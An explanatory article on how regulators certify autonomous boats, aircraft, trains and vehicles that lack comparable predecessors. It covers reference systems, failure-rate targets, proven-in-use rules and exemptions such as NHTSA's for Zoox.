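# Certifying autonomous systems that have no comparable predecessor

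## What does it mean to certify a new machine by the record of older ones?

Certification is a formal decision, by a public authority or a body that the authority recognises, that a system meets the safety requirements for its use. Airliners and commercial ships need it before they enter service. Regulators know roughly how often earlier machines of the same kind failed and which rules kept failures rare, and they judge a new machine largely against that record. This works well for the next model of a familiar airliner. It is much harder to do for an autonomous system, a machine that chooses how to act in its surroundings for at least part of its task, because there may be no earlier machine of the same kind to compare it with.

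The owner of a five-metre crewless boat that steers itself around a harbour, mapping the bottom with sonar, must deal with the Australian Maritime Safety Authority (AMSA) to run it commercially in Australia. According to AMSA's *Autonomous vessels in Australia*, Australian law defines "vessel" so broadly that crewless boats come under the same survey and crewing rules as any other. AMSA tells operators of crewless boats under 12 metres to apply for an exemption from the certificate of survey, which shows that a vessel meets national standards. It handles even these applications with a framework it already uses for conventional boats.

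The owner lacks assurance, which means both the work of producing justified confidence that a system is safe enough and the confidence itself. For a crewed survey launch, much of that work is already done. Similar launches have a failure history (the recorded accidents, faults and hours of use of systems already in service). A surveyor can take a well-kept launch as the reference system, an existing system with an accepted safety record against which to compare the new one. The comparison is good only within an operating domain, meaning the places, conditions and tasks for which the authority approves a system, so a clean record in sheltered harbours is weak evidence of safety on the open sea.

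The crewless boat may share its hull, battery and propeller with the launch, and the launch's record applies to those parts. But the launch also had a skipper, who was mostly responsible for avoiding collisions, so its record reflects the boat and the skipper together.

### Two ways to fail

The value of a failure history also depends on how the machine fails. Steering motors wear out at random times, but with enough of them in service, engineers can estimate a failure rate and fit a spare. A systematic failure, by contrast, comes from a mistake in design, specification, software or training, and recurs whenever the triggering conditions do. If the boat's detection software mistakes a kayak in low sun for glare on the water, every copy of the boat will do the same, and a second computer running the same software will not help. How often this happens depends on how often kayaks and low sun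 coincide, so a thousand trouble-free hours in a harbour without kayaks are very weak evidence that the boat will detect them elsewhere.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft, and its guidance on airliner systems, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), makes a similar distinction between errors and failures. Errors are mistakes in requirements, design or implementation. They can cause failures but do not count as failures themselves. Engineers traditionally caught them through inspection and exhaustive testing, which still works for simple systems. For complex or highly integrated systems, the FAA concedes that exhaustive testing may be impossible, because nobody can determine all the states the system can enter, or impractical, because there would be too many tests. It instead accepts "development assurance", a planned set of activities to show with adequate confidence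 that the developers have found and corrected their errors. These activities are more rigorous where a malfunction would do more harm. They provide evidence about how people built the system but no measured failure rate.

### Target, rules and evidence

A new machine can inherit a safety target, design rules, or evidence from older ones. People who argue about certification often switch between these without noticing.

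The target is the level of safety that the machine has to reach. AMSA (2020) set one for crewless vessels, whose use must be as safe as that of conventionally crewed vessels. An authority can set such a target for a machine with no past record, but "as safe as" could mean per hour or per voyage, and somebody has to decide how to count the benefit of having no crew at risk of drowning. More importantly, setting the target does not show that the vessel meets it.

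Design rules require the features and procedures that kept older machines safe, and they were written with particular machines in mind. *Uncrewed autonomous marine vessels test the limits of maritime safety frameworks* (Humphries, Horne and colleagues, 2022) describes existing maritime law as "predicated on the conventional crewed vessel". A rule about the view from the wheelhouse has no obvious meaning on a boat without a wheelhouse. The regulator can waive the rule, or work out its purpose and write a replacement that serves the same purpose. Writing a replacement takes longer and requires someone to know why the original rule exists.

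The most valuable thing an applicant can carry over from older machines, and the hardest, is their record as evidence about the new one. The FAA permits the use of such evidence for airliner systems, within limits. It calls a system "conventional" if the system's function, technology and intended use are all the same as, or closely similar to, those of approved systems in common use. For a very simple and conventional installation, satisfactory service experience may be enough, even where a failure could destroy the aircraft, provided that the design and the operating conditions are both closely similar. For a complex system, the applicant must rigorously establish similarity in every relevant attribute and show that the older design complies, which typically requires access to all of that design's data. A newcomer is unlikely to have that access for a competitor's product. Without a usable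 record, an applicant has to build confidence some other way, for instance with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated operating domain.

Certifiers can hold an autonomous survey boat to the same safety target as older boats and to some of the same rules. The older boats' record provides evidence about its hull and motor, but almost none about whether it will avoid a kayak.

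### Where one in a billion comes from

Airliner certification has a numerical target whose origin is unusually easy to trace. The target applies to failure conditions, which are states caused by one or more failures or errors and defined by their effect on the aircraft and the people in or near it. The FAA classes a failure condition as catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the airplane. Each catastrophic condition must be "extremely improbable", meaning that its average probability is on the order of one in a billion per flight hour or less, and that it is not expected to occur during the total operational life of all airplanes of the type. These two criteria are roughly consistent. A thousand aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years would log 90 million hours, and at one in a billion per hour the expected number of occurrences is 0.09.

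The figure goes back to the 1960s and to Concorde, the supersonic airliner. British regulators got there in three steps, as the FAA recounts them:

1. They took the probability of a severe accident to be on the order of one per million flight hours, or 10⁻⁶ per hour.
2. They roughly estimated that 10 percent of those accidents resulted from hazards in the design of aircraft systems. Accidents of that sort should therefore happen less than once in ten million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour.
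3. They assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions arising from its systems, and gave each an equal share: 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour.

The regulators took the last step for convenience. They cared about the total, but analysing every hazard to show that the sum stayed below 10⁻⁷ proved onerous and somewhat impractical, so they set a limit that engineers could check one condition at a time.

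The starting rate summarizes the failure history of similar aircraft. The 10 percent was a rough estimate, and the figure of a hundred catastrophic conditions was an assumption. If an aircraft had a thousand such conditions, each exactly at the limit, every one would pass when checked separately, but its systems alone would produce 10⁻⁶ severe accidents per hour, the entire rate the British began with.

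The FAA applies the number only to "statistically controllable" contributors to a hazard. Meeting it is not enough if a single failure would lead to a catastrophic condition, however low the calculated probability of that failure, or if relevant experience indicates that the condition can occur. The FAA adds that the values are not accident-rate goals. It first adopted the British approach in 1982 and has kept the Concorde values because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service. The record of older aircraft was therefore used both to set the number and to justify keeping it.

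The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) plans to apply the same target, one in a billion, to electric vertical take-off and landing aircraft (eVTOLs) that carry passengers over congested areas, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness. The policy is easy to defend, since people in a small air taxi over a city can reasonably expect the protection they would get in an airliner. The arithmetic behind the target is harder to transfer. The Federation explains the hundred conditions as an assumption about a typical large aircraft, and nobody derived that number from a battery-powered machine with half a dozen tilting propellers. The second step also looks doubtful if the aircraft has no pilot. The British attributed nine tenths of severe accidents to causes other than system design, but on an autonomous aircraft the pilot's share of those causes becomes a matter of system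 design.

### When no rule fits

US law gives the FAA two main tools for aircraft that its rules do not cover. The narrower one deals with a single unusual feature on an otherwise familiar machine. Under the FAA regulation *Special conditions*, if a "novel or unusual design feature" makes the existing standards inadequate or inappropriate, the agency writes extra standards for that product to establish a level of safety equivalent to that of the existing regulations.

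A current case is the automated takeoff system that Embraer wants to fit to its E195-E2 regional jet, reportedly the first for commercial passenger jets. *FAA Proposes Criteria for Embraer E195-E2 Automated Takeoff System* (Daleo, 2026) reports that the FAA's proposed special conditions concern the runway distance the aircraft needs, allowing for variations in the speed at which its nose comes up. These conditions are a small addition to a large body of settled rules. One-off decisions can also become general rules over time. In June 2026 the FAA proposed adding frequently used approvals to its airliner standards (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Proposes Part 25 Certification Updates*).

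The broader tool is for aircraft that belong to no category with its own standards. The FAA's 2014 text of the regulation gives gliders and airships as examples of these "special classes". For each design, the FAA takes whatever fits from the existing rules for airplanes, helicopters, engines and propellers, and adds new criteria that provide an equivalent level of safety. It has used this route for certain drones. The FAA's *Certification for Advanced Operations Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS)* describes a "durability and reliability" process in which applicants demonstrate that the drone is reliable, controllable and safe.

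The FAA's *Airworthiness Criteria* (2024) for the Joby JAS4-1 show how much work it takes to assemble certification criteria for a new kind of aircraft. The JAS4-1 is an air taxi for a pilot and four passengers, with six tilting electric engines. It takes off like a helicopter and cruises like an airplane. Joby applied for a type certificate, the FAA's approval of a design, in November 2018. The agency published draft criteria four years later, received responses from 46 commenters, and issued the final version in March 2024. It reused parts of its standards for small airplanes, engines and propellers, and wrote new criteria where no existing standard covered the aircraft's flight modes or its electric engines.

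Some of the reused wording did not fit the new aircraft. The FAA's draft carried over the phrase "loss of thrust" from older standards, and commenters asked what it meant. On a conventional aircraft, it meant that an engine had quit. On the JAS4-1, one computerised system controls both flight and propulsion. A fault in it could produce more or less thrust than the pilot commanded, and a tilting engine could stick at the wrong angle and push in the wrong direction. The FAA concluded that the assumptions behind the old requirements were "no longer valid" and defined a new term, "critical change of thrust", that covers both the size and direction of the thrust. The FAA was able to adapt another old requirement. Airplanes have to be able to glide, and helicopters have to be able to autorotate (descend on a rotor that the airflow keeps turning). The JAS4-1 has to be capable of a "controlled emergency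 landing", which the FAA intends as the equivalent of both.

All this was for an aircraft with a pilot on board. By 1 December 2026, no eVTOL air taxi had earned an FAA type certificate, according to AIN's *The year in eVTOLs* (2026), though missing rules were not the only reason for the delay. Wisk Aero wants to launch a four-passenger air taxi that flies itself from the first day of service. According to FLYING's *Breaking New Ground*, the company hopes to prove to the FAA that autonomous flight will be at least as safe as piloted flight. The safety target again comes from older aircraft, but Wisk will need evidence from somewhere other than their record.

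Regulators and applicants also have to decide how new a system is, and familiar components can make it seem less new than it is. One question in the short novelty test for cockpit equipment in EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation* is whether a design uses existing systems in new ways that change the crew's tasks or responsibilities. By that standard, an old autopilot in a new role is novel, even if every part of it has flown for years.

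A regulator can get this judgement wrong in two opposite ways. The first is to accept a false likeness and credit a new machine with a record that other machines earned. The survey boat passes because its hull, battery and motor match those of a thousand safe launches, though nobody has checked whether it can detect a kayak. The second is to reject the likeness, keep the inherited target, and demand direct proof that no applicant could supply. A single aircraft flying day and night would need about 114,000 years to log a billion hours. A boat owner facing such a demand leaves the boat unused and does the survey with a crewed launch, exposing the people aboard to whatever risk that carries.

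## Which safety rules depend on a comparison with similar systems?

Whether a new machine is similar enough to an old one is often a legal question, as it is for new medical devices and modified aircraft in the United States. The rules vary by industry in what must be similar and who must show it. For autonomous systems, the most important difference is what an applicant can do when nothing similar exists. European railway law offers a full alternative to the comparison, while American vehicle law offers an exemption that itself depends on a comparison.

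### A driverless train on an open line

European railways have an unusually explicit procedure. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013), a company that makes a significant change to a railway must identify the reasonably foreseeable hazards and show that the risks are acceptable. Novelty is one of the criteria for significance, so a driverless train would almost certainly count. The company can deal with each hazard in one or more of three ways:

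- apply a code of practice, such as a recognised technical specification for brakes;
- compare the new system with a reference system;
- estimate the risk explicitly and judge it against criteria based on European or national law.

The company does the work and carries the burden of proof. An independent assessor checks the process and the results but may not dictate which of the three methods the company uses.

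A reference system has to meet four conditions:

1. It has already shown an acceptable level of safety in use, and would still qualify for approval in the country where the company wants to make the change.
2. It has similar functions and interfaces.
3. It works under similar operational conditions.
4. It works under similar environmental conditions.

The first condition rules out an old signalling system with a spotless record if the authorities would refuse to approve it today. When a system meets all four conditions, the risks from the hazards it covers count as acceptable. The company may then take its safety requirements from the older system's safety analyses or records. If the new system deviates from the old one, the company must show that the new one is at least as safe.

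Some driverless metros have run for decades, but they can't serve as a reference for the main hazards of a driverless main-line train, because their operation and environment are too different. A typical driverless metro runs in tunnels or on fenced track, often with screen doors along the platforms. An open main line has level crossings, trespassers, fallen trees and platforms that anyone can step off. Rio Tinto has run driverless iron-ore trains across the Western Australian outback since 2018, and those do use level crossings. A company in Europe that used them as a reference would still have to argue that a remote mining railway resembles a commuter line, and that the mining trains would qualify for approval in a country such as Belgium.

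The applicant can make the comparison one hazard at a time. Codes of practice can cover the brakes and doors, and existing trains already have automatic equipment that enforces speed limits and signals. That leaves the work the driver did by looking and listening, such as noticing a car stuck on a crossing or a landslip ahead and deciding what to do about it. For hazards that neither a code nor a reference system covers, the Commission requires explicit risk estimation, which can be quantitative, qualitative or both.

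The Commission also sets numerical targets for failures of technical functions. If a failure could lead directly to an accident with multiple deaths, the company need not reduce the risk further once it has shown that the failure occurs at most once in a billion operating hours, the same figure used for Concorde. For an accident that typically affects very few people but kills at least one, the limit is once in ten million hours.

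These targets are hard to apply to the driver's job. The Commission's definition of a "technical system" excludes human operators and their actions, so the driver's lookout never had a numerical target. When software takes over, the lookout becomes a technical function, and a failure to see the car on the crossing could come under the billion-hour figure, which no human driver is likely to meet. The company can use a less demanding target if barriers outside the system, such as fences, make up the difference, or if it can demonstrate that the country's existing level of safety will be maintained. The second option again requires a comparison with human drivers, so the company would need to know how often they miss things.

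Two further requirements make the estimate hard to produce. Besides meeting the number, the company must control systematic failures through processes defined in "commonly acknowledged relevant standards". For a detector that learned from example images, the company first has to find a standard that its assessor accepts. The estimate must also be robust, meaning that minor changes to the assumptions must not lead to significantly different requirements. A first guess at how often a new detector will miss a person in fog can easily be wrong by a factor of ten. European law therefore does not rule out a train with no predecessor, but the company needs good data to get it approved.

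### Credit for hours already served

For systematic failures in electronics, engineers in many industries use IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, or ISO 26262, its counterpart for road vehicles. Both normally require developers to follow a prescribed process, much like the FAA's development assurance. Both also allow a component already in service to count as "proven in use" if it has operated for long enough without dangerous failure. Its developer can then use that record in place of some evidence about the development process.

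To rely on a component's operating record under IEC 61508, the developer has to document that the component has a clearly restricted and specified function and that the record belongs to one specific configuration. The earlier conditions of use must be the same as the new ones or sufficiently close. Where they differ, the developer has to show by analysis and testing that dangerous systematic faults are still unlikely enough. For a function in continuous use, the standard's statistical annex gives rough figures, at 95 percent confidence, ranging from about 300,000 hours without failure at the lowest of the four integrity levels to about 300 million at the highest.

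ISO 26262 has the same structure with different numbers. The candidate must be identical to a component already on the road, or have a very high degree of commonality with it. Its developer needs a record free of "observable incidents", meaning failures reported to the manufacturer that could have defeated one of the vehicle's safety goals. The standard grades hazards from A to D, with D the most demanding, and the hours without such an incident are:

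| Grade | Hours without an observable incident |
|---|---|
| A | 12 million |
| B and C | 120 million |
| D | 1.2 billion |

A part in a popular car can accumulate these hours. A million cars, each driven 400 hours a year, reach 1.2 billion hours in three years. A fleet of 5,000 robotaxis running 16 hours a day would need about 41 years. During that time, the developer would have to avoid any software change that made the earlier record inapplicable, or show for each change that the record still counted. Developers update driving software far too often for this to be realistic.

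The clauses are more useful for an autonomous machine's older components. A braking controller with a long history can qualify if the new software uses it much as human drivers did. That condition needs checking, because software might brake more often or more sharply than people do.

Neither standard requires a similar predecessor. A developer without one cannot use the shortcut, but can still follow the ordinary route of specifying, designing, reviewing and testing the component from the beginning. The difficulty for autonomous systems is that this route depends on someone being able to specify what the component should do.

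### Equivalence at sea

Shipping rules have allowed unusual designs for decades. The main treaty is the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), which each country enforces on ships that fly its flag. Where SOLAS requires a particular fitting or appliance, the flag state may accept a substitute if it is satisfied, "by trial thereof or otherwise", that the substitute is "at least as effective" (wording from South African law, as reproduced on acts.co.za). The substitute need not look or work like the original. This rule is easy to apply to a new type of fire pump, because it is possible to measure how much water each pump delivers. It is harder to apply to a replacement for a lookout, because nobody has measured a lookout's effectiveness in a comparable way.

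SOLAS also lets a flag state exempt ships with "features of a novel kind" from requirements that might seriously impede research into those features. The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, quotes the exemption in full. It covers the chapters on construction, fire protection, life-saving equipment and radio, but not the chapter on safety of navigation, even though navigation is where an autonomous ship differs most from what the old rules assumed.

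The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, later described two routes for such cases in its *Guidelines for the approval of alternatives and equivalents* (2013). The applicant can compare the new design with existing ones and show that it is as safe, or carry out a risk analysis and compare the result with overall criteria for acceptable risk. The second route does not require a reference ship.

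To decide whether a design needs a risk-based analysis at all, the flag state grades its novelty from 1 to 4. The grade depends on how much of a record the technology has and on whether its application is familiar:

| Application | Proven technology | Limited field history | New or unproven technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| New | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Only grade 1 counts as proven. Ordinary marine radar gets a 1 when it informs an officer on the bridge, but arguably a 2 when it feeds software that steers the ship, and the software itself could get a 4. On this scale, as in EASA's novelty test for cockpit equipment, a familiar component in an unfamiliar role counts as new. The IMO also warns applicants against claiming equivalence by replacing design measures with operational ones, a substitution that flag states should not normally permit. The warning would apply, for example,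 to an owner who answered doubts about a ship's detection system by promising to sail only in daylight.

In May 2026 the IMO adopted a code for autonomous and remotely operated ships. According to the IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships*, the code applies to cargo ships, took effect on 1 July 2026 and is not mandatory. The full text appears in the IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026). The code applies when the flag state considers it impracticable or insufficient to comply with the older instruments, which assume a crew on board.

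Applicants must still ensure the level of safety "expected of a conventional ship", much as Australia's maritime authority had already required for small crewless boats. They show this through a process that follows the 2013 guidelines, so a risk analysis can replace a comparison with a particular vessel. Applicants describe how and where the ship will operate, carry out a risk assessment, and agree the evaluation criteria with the flag state. The more complex, novel or risky the ship, the more detail they must provide. A flag state can also issue provisional certificates for a set period and area, so that a ship can start operating while its owner is still testing it.

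A ship must have a human master with the means to intervene when necessary, however autonomous it is. This makes the comparison easier, since part of the old system remains, but it also means the code provides no way to certify a ship that nobody oversees.

The phrase "expected of a conventional ship" is vague because it could refer to the average ship or a well-run one, and conventional ships have collisions that their crews cause. Because each applicant agrees on the criteria with one flag state, two countries could approve similar ships on different evidence. The IMO has some time to make the standard more specific, since it expects to adopt a mandatory code by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026) reports that a working group was due to start planning an "experience-building phase"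 in December 2026.

### Drones that are not too novel

A rulebook can depend on similarity without naming any reference system. STANAG 4671, a NATO airworthiness code for fixed-wing military drones, is an example. Australia's Defence Aviation Safety Authority (DASA) accepts it, with supplements, for large drones that will fly over populous areas. DASA's *Certified Category UAS* explains that the code was derived from European rules for small crewed aeroplanes.

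DASA acknowledges that, as of about 2021, designers and military authorities had not used the code much, so it lacked "a proven safety record". DASA accepts it anyway because international experts had reviewed it for many years and the European rules it was based on were sound. A set of rules with no failure history of its own can thus be considered credible because of the rules it derives from.

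DASA notes that both the code and its own guidance "inherently assume" that a drone's design, role and operating environment will not be excessively novel. A new drone must therefore be close enough to what the writers had in mind, but nobody has to find a matching drone with a good record. The applicant proposes a set of design requirements on that basis. The defence organisations that design or buy the drone have to compare the code's assumptions with the drone's configuration, role and environment, and watch for hazards that the code's writers missed.

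DASA's guidance covers drones that fly autonomously as well as those with a remote pilot, but STANAG 4671 excludes "non-deterministic flight", in which the flight profile is not set in advance or the crew cannot predict what the aircraft will do. It also excludes systems for sensing and avoiding other aircraft. DASA supplements STANAG 4671 in many areas but has not yet prescribed requirements for detecting and avoiding traffic, so an applicant whose drone needs that ability has to propose its own requirements for approval. The applicant cannot simply install the collision-avoidance equipment that airliners carry, because the algorithms may rely on climbs and turns that a drone cannot make.

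If a design is excessively novel, DASA must judge whether the applicant can expand its safety programme to identify and manage the unusual hazards, or whether the code is an insufficient basis for a safe design. The guidance sets no threshold for "excessively", so a designer could spend years on a drone before learning which answer applies. Early discussion with DASA is the obvious remedy, though it favours companies that already have a relationship with the authority.

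### American cars without a steering wheel

In the US, no authority approves a car before it goes on sale. Manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards. A vehicle that cannot meet a standard needs an exemption from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and 49 USC 30113 and its implementing regulation, Part 555, offer several grounds for one. For a car without manual controls, the manufacturer can argue that compliance would prevent it from selling a vehicle at least as safe overall as compliant ones. The manufacturer must supply the supporting analysis, and NHTSA decides after taking public comments. An exemption on this ground lasts up to two years, is renewable, and covers at most 2,500 vehicles in any 12 months.

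The leading case is a robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals, made by Amazon-owned Zoox. NHTSA (2026) exempted the vehicle from parts of eight standards, including those for windshield wipers, mirrors, brakes and crash protection, from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028. It was the agency's first Part 555 exemption for a passenger-carrying automated vehicle without manual driving controls, according to Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*. Zoox may deploy 2,500 of the vehicles a year but may not sell them to the public (Carrier Management, 2026).

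Any compliant car can serve as the similar system for these standards. Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026) gives the example of stopping distance, where the robotaxi has to do at least as well as a car with a brake pedal. No federal standard covers the harder question of whether the robotaxi recognises that it should stop. The standards apply to vehicles, and regulating drivers has always been left to others. NHTSA acknowledged in its decision that it has no performance requirements for the system that replaces the driver, and no authority to demand a higher level of safety when deciding on an exemption. The robotaxi therefore passed the comparison, but this did not settle whether it drives as safely as a person.

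NHTSA did consider the driving system. Carrier Management reports that the agency's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, was confident that the vehicle's equipment exceeded what the waived standards require, but still wanted to make sure that the driving system would "operate appropriately". Under the agency's conditions, Zoox must report crashes and inappropriate stops, and NHTSA controls the company's operations through authorisations that it can expand as the technology matures. These conditions give the agency information about the driving system that the standards do not, but they exist only because Zoox's car lacked some conventional equipment.

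A company whose robotaxi met every standard would need no exemption and could sell it without showing NHTSA any comparison. As of August 2026, Tesla had not sought approval for its two-seat Cybercab, and Axios considered it unlikely to do so after the Zoox decision. NHTSA can order a recall if a driving system proves defective, but the cars would already be on the road.

The arguments over Zoox's application concerned the same gap. TTD, a federation of American transport unions, argued that reliance on software and remote systems creates risks distinct from those of human-driven vehicles, so Zoox had not shown equivalent safety. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, replied in effect that rules designed around human drivers add nothing when a vehicle achieves safety through systems with "no human-driver analog". Both are right that the old comparison does not cover the driving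 system. R Street recommends judging vehicles by their safety outcomes, which is reasonable but requires evidence about those outcomes. The unions' position also has a weakness, because rejecting the petition for lack of evidence would restrict one way of collecting it.

NHTSA can also allow such a vehicle on the road without requiring the applicant to prove overall equivalence. A different section of the statute, 30114(a), lets the agency exempt vehicles for purposes such as research and demonstrations, on terms it considers necessary. NHTSA used this section in August 2025, before the commercial exemption, to grant Zoox a demonstration exemption, which its announcement described as the first for American-built vehicles under its automated vehicle programme. Such an exemption does not cover ordinary commercial service.

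NHTSA plans to rewrite several standards so that vehicles without manual controls can comply, after which individual exemptions "may no longer be necessary". It has also begun developing performance standards for automated driving, which Axios expects to take about three years. If the rewritten equipment standards come first, companies will for a time face neither a comparison requirement nor a federal standard for automated driving.

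| Rule | What must be similar | Who must show it | If nothing similar exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation 402/2013, European railways | Functions, interfaces, operational and environmental conditions | The company making the change, with an independent assessor | Explicit risk estimation |
| Proven-in-use clauses, IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 | The component and its use, identical or nearly so | The developer | The full development process, with no credit for past service |
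| SOLAS and the autonomous ships code | The effect of a substitute, or the safety expected of a conventional ship | The applicant, to the flag state | Risk analysis against agreed criteria, or a limited exemption for novel features |
| STANAG 4671, as Australia applies it | Design, role and environment, to those the code assumes | The applicant and the defence organisations involved | A wider safety programme, or rejection of the code as a basis |
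| 49 USC 30113 and Part 555, US vehicles | Overall safety, to that of compliant vehicles | The manufacturer, to NHTSA | No exemption on this ground, though NHTSA can permit demonstrations |

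## Why does the comparison fail for autonomous systems?

Bedford, Quigley and Walls (2006), in *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design*, express a system's overall reliability as a function of its design, production, use, maintenance and later modifications. An old machine's failure record is good evidence about a new machine if these factors stay roughly the same, or if someone can correct for the differences. Replacing the operator with software changes both the design and the use, and it usually makes later modifications more frequent.

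### What the crew did without logging it

Suppose the steering controller on a crewed survey launch sticks once every 100 hours, and the skipper corrects it 999 times in 1,000. The launch will have one steering incident per 100,000 hours, which looks excellent. A crewless boat with the same controller could have one every 100 hours. Few skippers would write down a correction that took two seconds, so nobody can recover the true fault rate from the launch's log.

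On conventional vessels, the human operator typically deals with unforeseen circumstances by adapting the equipment or limiting the damage, according to Rajabally and Wylie in *Maritime Autonomy and Safety at Sea*. Howard, Chilcott and Parkin point out in *Unmanned and autonomous maritime* that the safety cases for modern ship technologies depend on expert operators being present.

Accident figures alone can't show whether removing the human operator would raise or lower the number of accidents. Supporters of autonomy often argue that people cause most accidents. Rajabally and Wylie cite European figures in which the human element influenced 81.1 percent of the contributing factors in marine accidents and incidents from 2014 to 2021. AVweb's *AOPA’s Annual Safety Report Shows Rise In Accidents, Decline In Fatalities* puts the pilot-related share of American light aircraft accidents at around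 70 percent. These are good reasons to want a better operator, and software may turn out to be one. But the figures cover only things that went wrong, so they include the faults people introduced and leave out most of the faults people caught, which would also have to be estimated. Rajabally and Wylie think that only prolonged experience with autonomous ships will settle the question.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

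Traditional safety engineering deals mostly with what happens when a part fails, but an autonomous machine can cause an accident with every part working. One cause is a wrong specification. For example, a delivery drone whose designers specify that it should land on any clear, flat surface might land on the glass roof of a conservatory and fall through. Another cause is misperception, as when the drone's camera is working normally but detects a thin overhead wire too late.

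Howard and colleagues call this a new assurance challenge, because the system has to be safe "in the absence of a failure". Ten million hours of data on how often older drones' motors and batteries wore out would not help predict either accident. Rajabally and Wylie add that software failure rates are much harder to quantify than hardware rates, if they can be quantified at all. They describe a risk assessment tool for autonomous ships, which the consultancy arm of the classification society DNV developed for the European Maritime Safety Agency. The tool's risk matrix sets the severity of the worst outcome against the effectiveness of the safeguards, and does not use event likelihood.

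### Same drone, different town

How often the drone hits a wire depends heavily on where it flies. Suppose it fails to see one wire in 50. On a new estate with buried cables, it might encounter a wire once in 1,000 flights and so hit one every 50,000 flights. In an older town, it might encounter one every ten flights and hit one every 500, which is a hundred times as often.

Location matters for crewed aircraft too, but a licensed pilot has learned about wires in general and can be more careful in an unfamiliar town. Nobody can assume that a detector trained on images of other places has either ability. Bedford and colleagues express this dependence on conditions as a range, from the lowest failure rate to the highest across all the conditions that the design allows. They warn that it does not always make sense to assign probabilities to those conditions, because designers and users choose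 them, as a delivery company does when it expands into older towns.

Software updates cause a similar problem without anyone moving the drone. In the simplest version of Bedford and colleagues' formula, later changes have a plus sign, since engineers make them in response to experience and they normally improve reliability. An update to a detector can go either way. If engineers tune the drone to stop swerving away from birds, they may also make it slower to react to wires. The airframe and model name stay the same, so the old hours still appear to count. (The best-known case of new software in a familiar airframe is the Boeing 737 MAX, which had a pilot.)

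Manufacturers may also replace a design before it has flown enough hours to show how safe it is. A fleet of 200 drones, each flying 1,000 hours a year, would log 400,000 hours in two years. If a serious crash happened once per million hours on average, the fleet would have about a two-in-three chance of retiring without one. A design twice as dangerous would still do so nearly half the time. The manufacturer could then introduce the next model as the successor to a design with no serious crashes, but neither the manufacturer nor the regulator would know which of the two crash rates the retired design had.

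### One delivery drone, three records

Suppose a drone weighs ten kilograms, flies itself, and belongs to a fleet that logs a million hours a year. A regulator who wants it to be as safe as comparable aircraft has to decide which aircraft are comparable.

Light aircraft fly at fairly low altitudes and have decades of statistics. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association's *McSpadden Report* counts 1,097 accidents in 2023 in American general aviation, which is mostly light aircraft, and 186 of them were fatal. That comes to 3.86 accidents and 0.65 fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours. The choice of year matters little, since the fatal rate in the FAA's *General Aviation Safety Fact Sheet* (2025) stays between 0.68 and 0.95 from fiscal 2017 to 2024.

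The US Air Force's large drones are closer in technology. The Air Force Safety Center's *Safety at center of growing RPA requirement* gives a rate of 3.83 "Class A" flight mishaps per 100,000 hours for fiscal 2011. A Class A mishap destroys the aircraft or does damage above a cost threshold. The Air Force raised that threshold from $1 million to $2 million around 2010, which can lower the rate even if the drones are no safer.

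By fiscal 2017 the MQ-9 Reaper's rate of Class A mishaps was down to 1.37 per 100,000 hours, or four in 292,000 hours, according to Air Force Times' *Number of Air Force drone related mishaps has remained steady since 2011* (2018). All three of the service's large drones had high mishap rates when they were introduced, and the rates fell as crews got more practice. The Air Force Safety Center credits pilot training and changes to the airframes. The regulator would therefore have to choose whether to compare the delivery drone, which is new, with the Reaper when it was new or with the mature Reaper.

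Model aircraft are closest in size, and they have the best reputation. The EU gave club flying its own rules because of its "excellent safety record", according to the British Model Flying Association's *Legal Controls Over Model Flying*. The evidence for this reputation is thin. A *Safety comes first* column in the American magazine *Model Aviation* gives a "guesstimate" that model aircraft have killed fewer than six bystanders worldwide in the history of the hobby. A 1980s *Safety comes first* column discusses incidents known from insurance claims and supports a proposal for a simple accident report form. In 2022 Britain's Civil Aviation Authority was still trying to establish how safe drones and model aircraft were. It sent a survey to 277,245 known flyers and operators and received 32,933 responses.

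Nobody logged the hours either, so the death rate can't be calculated. Six deaths in 10 million hours would be 0.06 per 100,000 hours, and six in a billion hours would be 0.0006. Both hour totals are hypothetical, but neither is clearly unreasonable.

| Comparison class | What the record counts | Per 100,000 hours | For the drone fleet, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light aircraft, 2023 | All accidents | 3.86 | 39 |
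| Light aircraft, 2023 | Fatal accidents | 0.65 | 6.5 |
| US Air Force large drones, fiscal 2011 | Class A mishaps | 3.83 | 38 |
| MQ-9 Reaper, fiscal 2017 | Class A mishaps | 1.37 | 14 |
| Model aircraft | Bystander deaths | 0.0006 to 0.06, with invented hours | 0.006 to 0.6 |

The 3.86 and the 3.83 count different things, although they look interchangeable. More importantly, fatal accidents in light aircraft mostly kill the people on board. *Towards a New Paradigm of UAV Safety* (2018) points out that a drone's only potential casualties are people on the ground, and therefore recommends designing drones to be "safe-to-crash" instead of crash-free.

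A regulator who copied the fatal accident rate for light aircraft would accept 6.5 fatal accidents a year, all of them killing bystanders. One who copied the overall accident rate, and assumed that one drone crash in 1,000 kills somebody, would accept about one death every 26 years. Both could call the result "as safe as light aircraft". Across the whole table, the standard would allow between 0.006 and 6.5 fatal accidents a year, a difference of about a thousandfold.

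The rate of bystander deaths would be the most useful figure, but aviation records are a poor source for it. According to the CAA's *Annual Safety Review 2024* (2025), deaths of people outside the aircraft are not always reportable to the authority. Researchers who model drone risk have mostly had to assume a crash rate. *Data-driven risk analysis of unmanned aircraft system operations* (2022) describes studies that used rates of between one and ten accidents per 100,000 hours, based on expert opinion. That range includes both the light-aircraft accident rate and the military mishap rates, so it does not help to choose between them.

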